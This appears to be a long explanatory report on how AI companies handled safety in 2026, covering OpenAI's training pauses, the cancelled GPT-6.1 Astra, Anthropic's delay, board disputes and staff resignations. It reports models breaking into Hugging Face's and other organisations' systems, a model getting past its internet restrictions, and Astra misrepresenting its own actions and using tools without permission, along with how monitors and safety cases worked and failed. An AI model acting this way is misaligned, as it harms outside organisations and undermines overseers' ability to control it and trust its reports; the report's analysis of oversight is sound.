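Two weeks later, safety staff had more power over OpenAI's research than at any other time known to outsiders. In July several of the company's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and in August OpenAI said it had paused AI training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety.

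Safety teams gained compute as well as time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that safety and alignment projects would be the first to move to the more secure systems the company now required. According to the newsletter The Deep View, Altman told TIME that OpenAI had redirected a significant amount of compute and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, but he gave no figures.

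The new monitoring rules also gave them limited authority to stop work. If the system raises its most serious alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to continue, whereas NASA's managers had asked engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger. But the rule covers only what the monitoring flags, so a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe can't use it to delay a release.

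The slowdown was short. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back, and in September it released the first Astra model. But Glaese said in August that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*), and some smaller experiments were still on hold in September.

A second pause began that month, after a model in training got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run, then suspended all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. In its safety case for the work, the company had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring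 raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Writing down the assumptions in advance helped staff identify the one that had failed.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. By then, its testers had used AI agents to attack the few remaining connections between the training systems and the outside world. The agents found weaknesses in almost every one (Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*), which gave the testers good evidence that the pause was justified.

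Both pauses mainly delayed research. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running, so the company went on earning money from them.

### The cancelled release

In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (relayed in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

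Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* summarises the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Journal. The model misrepresented its own actions to users more often than earlier versions had, and it used outside tools and took actions without asking permission. It had improved in other ways, such as being less "lazy", but it fell short of the company's standards for release. OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further and use it in later versions. The company describes the model as held back for more time.

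This is the clearest public case of safety tests stopping a planned launch at OpenAI. The timing was awkward because Anthropic launched a rival model the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. But OpenAI gave up less than it seems. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the withheld model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, so customers might not have liked it. OpenAI also had GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs a fifth as much as Astra, to show at the conference. Nobody outside the company knows whether product managers pushed for the release or were glad to drop it.

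### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic at first saw no need to follow OpenAI. In August it published a 186-page risk report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it kept to the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

In late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had planned to begin this first and longest stage of training in November, but will now wait until January, or longer if safety work has not progressed enough. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving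 more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Most of the first group came from the teams that train and run Anthropic's models, so the change slowed those teams as well as strengthening safety.

Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic has postponed some launches because it could not yet prevent misuse. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop a more powerful one.

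According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic's six-week delay is a larger concession than it would have been in 2025, when a delay would have had to last 12 weeks to give up as much progress. But Anthropic has stopped only the pre-training of one model, and Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

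### Safety's share of staff and compute

None of these announcements reveals what share of a company's resources goes to safety. The figures that do exist measure different things.

The most quoted figure is OpenAI's 20% for monitoring, which appears in The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's own post defines it more narrowly, as roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model rather than updating its weights. If the monitored work used 30% of the company's compute, monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI has not published the actual share, and the overhead varies considerably between kinds of work.

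Staff numbers have similar problems. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) puts Anthropic's workforce at 3,000 in December 2025. The 100 people Anthropic is now moving would have been about 3% of that, but the company has probably grown since, and they would make up a larger share of its technical staff. The transfer also doesn't show how many people already worked on safety. Beijing Business Today reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the "dozens" Amodei mentioned. The report may be wrong, or it may include people who keep services running.

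CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that about 60 of Anthropic's research teams work on identifying threats, building safeguards and studying AI's economic effects. This doesn't show how many people work on safety, because a team might have three members or thirty, and economists are not usually counted as safety staff. Counting only OpenAI's Superalignment team is a much narrower measure. Its 25 people were about 3% of the roughly 770 who worked at OpenAI in late 2023, but that share leaves out the people who were making ChatGPT safer at the time.

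Some work would be hard to classify even with perfect records. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and fixing a security flaw protects both the public and the company's trade secrets. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and one could reasonably count all of that work as safety or none of it. Comparing companies usefully would require a common list of activities, the hours and compute spent on each, and a separate line for research that safety staff chose themselves.

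### Why safety teams gained ground in 2026

The timing of OpenAI's pauses suggests that incidents prompted them. One came a few weeks after the July attack, and another came a few days after the September escape. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. Altman also mentioned signs of misalignment in several models and unexpectedly fast progress.

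But other companies responded differently to their own incidents. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic waited until November to delay training and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Meta was speeding up while OpenAI slowed down, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. An incident therefore seems to create an opportunity for safety staff, but leaders may not act on it.

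The rule on "Critical" models in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had also bound the company in advance. When testers could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, the company slowed the model's development, "as required" by that policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The policy tied a test result to a particular consequence, whereas the Superalignment pledge had no yearly amount, no agreed measure and no date before 2027 on which anyone could say that OpenAI had broken it. Even so, the company's own staff decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its leaders can rewrite the policy, as they began to do that month.

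Regulation's role in the delays is harder to assess. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. In August, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, described growing efforts in Congress to pass an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due in the week that OpenAI cancelled its model. No public evidence shows that a regulator ordered any of the delays. Much of this pressure was also a response to the same incidents, so its timing can't separate the effect of regulation from that of the incidents. Delays just before a new law took effect, in a period without incidents, would be stronger evidence that regulation played a part.

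Customers and investors may reward caution, or at least not punish it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, though one day's trading is weak evidence. Amodei argues that good practices also spread through recruitment. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes his account of asking new recruits which Anthropic safety practice had attracted them and having them tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then became more interested in the practice. thezvi suspects that some recruits name a safety practice mainly to fit in. If customers were the main reason safety teams gain ground, the teams should gain most in work that customers notice, such as stopping a model from acting without permission, and least in research on future systems. The reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra fit this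 pattern, but Anthropic's delay of a model that no customer has seen does not.

Founders' beliefs have influenced Anthropic's decisions since before any of these pressures existed. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts how Amodei held back the first version of Claude in 2022, when the company had about 50 employees. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But beliefs can't explain why the same chief executive rejected a pause in August 2026 and then delayed training in November. They also can't explain why OpenAI's leaders said in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction and then refused compute to the team that was supposed to prevent it.

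Pressure from staff is the explanation with the least public evidence, partly because successful objections rarely become public. One exception dates from February 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a Spanish-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that members of the safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own launches, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less dangerous than the team had feared, and Anthropic then released it slightly late.

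At OpenAI in 2026, safety work gained power while several of its leaders were leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the heads of safety and ethics and the chief futurist, who had led Mission Alignment until February, all left around the time of the August slowdown. One source called the wider group of departures an overdue removal of underperforming managers. The people who left may have argued for the slowdown and lost patience before it came. Alternatively, Altman and the research leaders may have decided on it largely without them, in which case the same few people could reverse it.

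## How AI company leaders and boards have handled safety disputes

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, so in principle it has the final say when executives and their critics disagree about safety. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but four days later the company agreed to take him back. Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a rival. Witnesses testified under oath, and the court released depositions and private messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury ruled for OpenAI in May 2026. But the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board.

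### What OpenAI's directors said they had not been told

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's six directors had a duty to its mission, not to investors. Three of the directors worked for the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and AI safety researcher Helen Toner.

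*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a deposition in which McCauley agreed that six matters had contributed to the decision to fire Altman. Several involved a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor. For each matter, the table lists the safety question separately from the alleged dishonesty or silence.

| Matter | Safety question | Alleged failure of candour |
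|---|---|---|
| Three changes to GPT-4 | Whether the joint safety board had approved them | Altman said it had approved all three |
| A test of GPT-4 in India | It went ahead without the joint board's review | Altman did not tell the directors |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whether it needed the joint board's review | Altman misreported the legal department's advice |
| ChatGPT's launch | None stated | Altman did not tell the directors beforehand |
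| Toner's seat on the board | None | Altman misreported McCauley's opinion |
| New directors | Whether to add an AI safety expert | None stated, but Altman allegedly stalled |

Five of the six complaints are about candour. Three concern a safety review, but none of the six is a claim that a particular product was dangerous.

McCauley testified that only one of the three changes had passed review, Courthouse News reports. Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and were used to not being informed, according to the Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of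 four of his children.

The ChatGPT complaint is probably the weakest. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* points out that the underlying model had been public since March 2022 and that nobody expected the chatbot to become so popular. It adds that Altman would clearly have been at fault only if the board had set a rule about what he had to report, and no such rule has become public.

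The argument over new directors was partly about the board's purpose. The board had considered four AI safety researchers. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead, and that he contributed significantly to the deadlock. A fast-growing company could reasonably want directors who understood business, but they might also have been less likely to challenge its chief executive. Toner was more suspicious of an earlier proposal, in April 2023, to remove D'Angelo over a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a chatbot service that used models from OpenAI and its competitors, but the board had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training rival models would disqualify a director.

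### The memos and the dismissal

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He had thought removal was impossible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman, but several directors then left in quick succession. In the autumn of 2023 the independent directors asked him for evidence. He wrote them a 52-page memo, in which he began by accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing e-mail and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a memo about Brockman.

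Most of the screenshots in the first memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. For example, he accused Altman of misreporting legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo, but he had not spoken to the lawyer and did not know whether the model had gone through the joint safety board. He told Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. The accusation may still have been right, and McCauley said she had seen screenshots that supported it. Sutskever could not recall any director suggesting interviews with the people named in the memo, and he thought the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process.

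Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as board chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day, and the directors made Murati interim chief executive.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. He later testified that he had changed his mind because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

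Some employees signed without endorsing Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Employees with that concern were in practice choosing between Altman's return to OpenAI and his move to Microsoft.

Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Heath describes a text exchange in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares. If current staff held all of the $25 billion, their average stake was more than $30 million, though actual holdings were very unequal. The independent directors had no such stake, which made them harder to influence with money but also meant they were asking others to bear the financial cost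 of their decision.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return. He testified that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff if necessary (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). One of Musk's lawyers called Nadella instrumental in the reinstatement. Both descriptions can be true, because Microsoft's willingness to hire the staff made their threat to leave credible, in Hirschman's terms, and so put pressure on the board without a demand.

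The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about "an evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra). Publishing examples from the evidence might have exposed the executives who had supplied them, but without examples, employees had little reason to side with the board.

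The directors also disagreed with the executives about what the mission required. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. In principle, a nonprofit set up to benefit humanity could conclude that humanity would be better off without its company. But the employees would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, so closing OpenAI would not have ended the work. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. According to Sutskever, those talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

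On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined.

### Altman's account and the outside review

At the trial, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board. He spoke of misunderstandings and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and criticised how the directors had handled it.

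The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for a special committee of the new board, agreed with part of that criticism. According to a summary of its findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the earlier directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale also found that their public statement had accurately described their reasons and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. It concluded that they had the legal discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring it, so this conclusion does not mean that Altman had done nothing wrong.

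The summary also attributes the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security or the pace of development. That is compatible with McCauley's list, because half of her complaints were about whether the directors could believe what they heard about safety reviews. She did not accuse Altman of releasing a dangerous product, but directors who can't rely on such information can't oversee safety, even if every product so far has been harmless. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, similarly said at the trial that if Altman had skipped a review and misled people about it, the board should not have accepted that even if the model turned out to be safe.

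The review's independence is open to question. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. McCauley had worried that Taylor was too close to Altman to be impartial, but Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. OpenAI published the summary but not the full report, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale dealt with each complaint.

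### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

After the review, the new board set up a whistleblower hotline and, in May 2024, a Safety and Security Committee. Taylor chaired the committee, and its other members were D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment (OpenAI, 2024). As a member, Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June.

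The committee changed in September 2024, after it completed a 90-day review. Altman and Taylor left, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Managers would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, gained the power to delay a release until it was satisfied (The Decoder). Its remit goes beyond catastrophes; Kolter told the Associated Press that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm users' mental health (Fortune (2025)).

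In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions. Under the Delaware terms (Delaware News, 2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the corporation, and may observe the corporation's board. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

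The only public evidence of how the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. The published extracts do not include the reasons for the delays or their length, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee prevented a serious mistake or waited a few days for a missing test result.

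Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that it has any staff. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026), but the corporation employs them and its managers set their priorities. In September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the corporation's board. The agreements required a second such director by late October, but OpenAI had not yet named one. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a grant-making organisation. That description is hard to reconcile with the nonprofit's power to stop the corporation's releases.

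The Hugging Face attack showed another limit of the power to halt releases, which would have come too late because the models involved were still in testing. According to the coalition, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of its models on 27 June 2026 but advised that the test did not have to stop. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, staff patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The Delaware terms let the committee oversee development and require other precautions, but they mention halting only releases. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Nobody has disclosed what its members knew before the attack, or whether they had any part in the pauses that followed.

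### Anthropic's trust and DeepMind's councils

Anthropic gives outsiders a say over who sits on its board through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors after consulting it. Their special class of shares lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors, with the number rising in stages to a majority. They elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. They are entitled to notice of actions that could significantly change the company, and the latest version of its safety policy also requires their approval for some risk reports.

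Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a release. A trustee who objected to next week's launch would have to persuade directors whom the trust chose but who don't take instructions from it. The trust's founding terms also let a large enough majority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this as a safeguard in case the arrangement failed, but it leaves the trust least secure when shareholders unite against it.

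Google DeepMind has internal safety councils. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, led by two executives, reviews research and products against Google's AI principles. An AGI Safety Council under Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, works on risks from more powerful future systems. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous capability level can go on general release only after a suitable governance body accepts its safety case. The framework lists both councils, and a third at Google, as examples of such bodies. DeepMind spent several years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give it more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

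| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who its members are | Part-time directors of the nonprofit | Outsiders who choose their successors | Google DeepMind staff, led by executives |
| Information | Briefings from managers; the chair observes the corporation's board | Notice of major changes; some risk reports | Direct access through members' own jobs |
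| Stop authority | Can halt a release | Can withhold approval of some risk reports; otherwise acts through directors | Can reject the safety case for a dangerous model |
| Publicly known use | Two formal delays | Choice of directors | No known halt |

The most independent bodies seem to have the least information. DeepMind's council members can see problems as they arise, but they work for the company whose products they judge. Anthropic's trustees are independent enough to offend its managers but depend on them for most of what they know. OpenAI's committee is somewhere in between.

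So far, the power to delay releases has worked better than the power to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors tried dismissal and lost their seats, while Kolter's committee has asked for delays and, by his account, got them. A short delay gives employees no reason to resign and investors no reason to intervene. But the committee may have met no resistance only because it asked for delays that managers were willing to accept. A better test would be a release that the chief executive wanted and the committee refused. No such case is public, nor is any case in which Anthropic's trustees refused to approve a risk report or DeepMind's councils rejected a safety case, so these powers remain largely untested.

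### Google and Project Maven

Executives have sometimes given in to staff when no formal body was involved. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Many employees learned about it only in early 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

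Google at first defended the work, saying the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

The objectors won more than most safety teams have, partly because the concession cost Google little. Greene reportedly put the contract at $9 million, when Google's annual revenue was over $100 billion, although internal e-mails showed that much more was expected in later years. But the objectors did not get everything they asked for. Google completed the existing contract and kept working with the military in other areas, and in February 2025 it dropped the passages on weapons and surveillance from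 its principles. The principles had depended on the executives who wrote them, and no outside body had to approve the change.

The Maven dispute at Google was about how customers should use AI rather than whether a model was safe, but there, as in the OpenAI crisis, leaders changed course after many hard-to-replace employees acted together. Google's employees wanted more restraint, while OpenAI's secured the return of a chief executive whom several directors did not trust to report on safety. Collective pressure from staff can therefore change leaders' decisions, but it helps safety only when most of the staff want it to.

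### Security warnings at OpenAI

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, worried that staff were not properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. According to DT Next's reprint, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures. They also said colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

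Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes all such concerns seriously, has internal channels for them and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development while it strengthened security. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so readers have reason for some caution, but its reporters had seen the messages, and OpenAI's published response did not dispute that they existed.

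Some outside researchers described a similar reception. In July a security company called Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems that could have let it read employees' Slack messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group reported a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' conversations, but the report made no progress through the official programme until one of the group's members contacted Stuckey and their own friends at the company. Both cases ended reasonably well.

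The employees' warning about monitoring was accurate in at least one important respect. As Not For Private Gain notes, OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the Hugging Face attack that the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on the tests involved. The company took about a week to realise that its models were responsible. Working monitors might have alerted staff sooner, but staff might not have acted, since they had already seen suspicious activity and let the test continue. The Times report does not establish how many other warnings the executives received that spring, or how many were groundless.

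Some OpenAI employees had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Several former employees said they were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. These concerns were about operational security rather than the monitoring of AI models, so the two reports should not count as repeated warnings about a single fault.

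According to employees, Brockman and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and Altman was not closely involved. Published accounts do not show whether the warnings reached Kolter's committee, which has no known staff of its own to look for them. If they did not, the committee, much like the directors in 2023, had the authority to act but depended on executives to tell it when to act.

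## Resignations, open letters and dismissals at AI companies

An employee whose warning gets no further than an executive can keep arguing, publish a letter with colleagues, or leave. Staff at AI companies have done all three, and some lost their jobs while still arguing. The table compares the best-known cases. Its last column lists later events, which the objectors did not necessarily cause.

| Case | Request | Personal cost | What followed |
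|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | An explanation of why managers had rejected a paper | Her job | Google revised its rules on research review and staff departures |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Better security against theft | His job | No known change |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | More effort and compute for safety | A senior post, though he soon had another | OpenAI disbanded his team and set up a safety committee |
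| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | Freedom to criticise and anonymous ways to report | Serving OpenAI staff hid their names | OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing specific | His job | No known change |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | Alternatives to advertising in ChatGPT | Her job | OpenAI went ahead with advertising |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Government help in building ways to slow AI | Probably little, since leaders signed too | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea |
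| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | That researchers demand different conditions | His job and unvested shares | Leaders repeated calls for a slowdown |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Outside auditors and models that people can monitor | Their jobs | OpenAI agreed in principle and gave auditors limited access |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, after managers had repeatedly refused his Superalignment team computing power. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and asked the company to put far more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for its next models. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) mentions reports that OpenAI had just rushed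 a new model, GPT-4o, through safety testing in one week. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

On the day Leike posted his criticism, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox why so few former employees had said anything similar. OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to disparage it and not to reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

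Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On 23 May, less than a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise to them.

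OpenAI dropped the threat because of publicity, before any court or regulator forced it to. Piper had documents, the clause was hard to defend, and OpenAI gave up very little by removing it. Leike had asked for a much bigger change, to the whole company's priorities.

Altman said OpenAI had never cancelled the vested equity of former employees who refused to sign non-disparagement agreements, but the threat could still have kept people quiet. The small number of critics punished before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that staff had little to criticise. The agreements also make it hard to compare resignations over time, because public protests may have become more common after 2024 partly because people were free to explain why they left.

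### Resignations in 2026

In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that some of the researchers who built safeguards at leading AI companies had publicly quit within a week. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He said that he and the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not name a decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so its managers could have agreed with the letter without changing anything.

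Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the New York Times that people had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit this. She suggested charging businesses more to subsidise free users, or giving an independent body binding power over personal data. Adopting these proposals would have meant OpenAI giving up money or control. The company said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it went ahead.

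Jacob Coxon reached far more people than either of them. He had researched model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he accused both companies on X of "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed they needed to win the race because no rival would be as responsible.

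Axios' *Scoop* reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He kept some financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI equity, but gave up the Anthropic shares shortly before a very large stock market listing. People have less reason to suspect self-promotion when a warning costs the speaker that much, though the cost is not evidence that the warning is correct.

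Two senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said and stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Their posts confirmed that Coxon had described a common view inside the company, and showed that people at Anthropic, at least, could say such things publicly without resigning first.

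Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon gave no examples of leaders ignoring a warning, named no project to stop and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz made a similar complaint, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing that the companies kept private. Forlini still saw some value in the post, since it might help others speak without having to prove everything.

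The criticism is fair if Coxon knew of particular misconduct and left it out. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that he feared it would have to cut corners later. Someone who objects to the race itself may have no evidence of wrongdoing to publish, because everyone involved may be following the rules. However, outsiders can't check such a charge, and it gives a regulator nothing to investigate.

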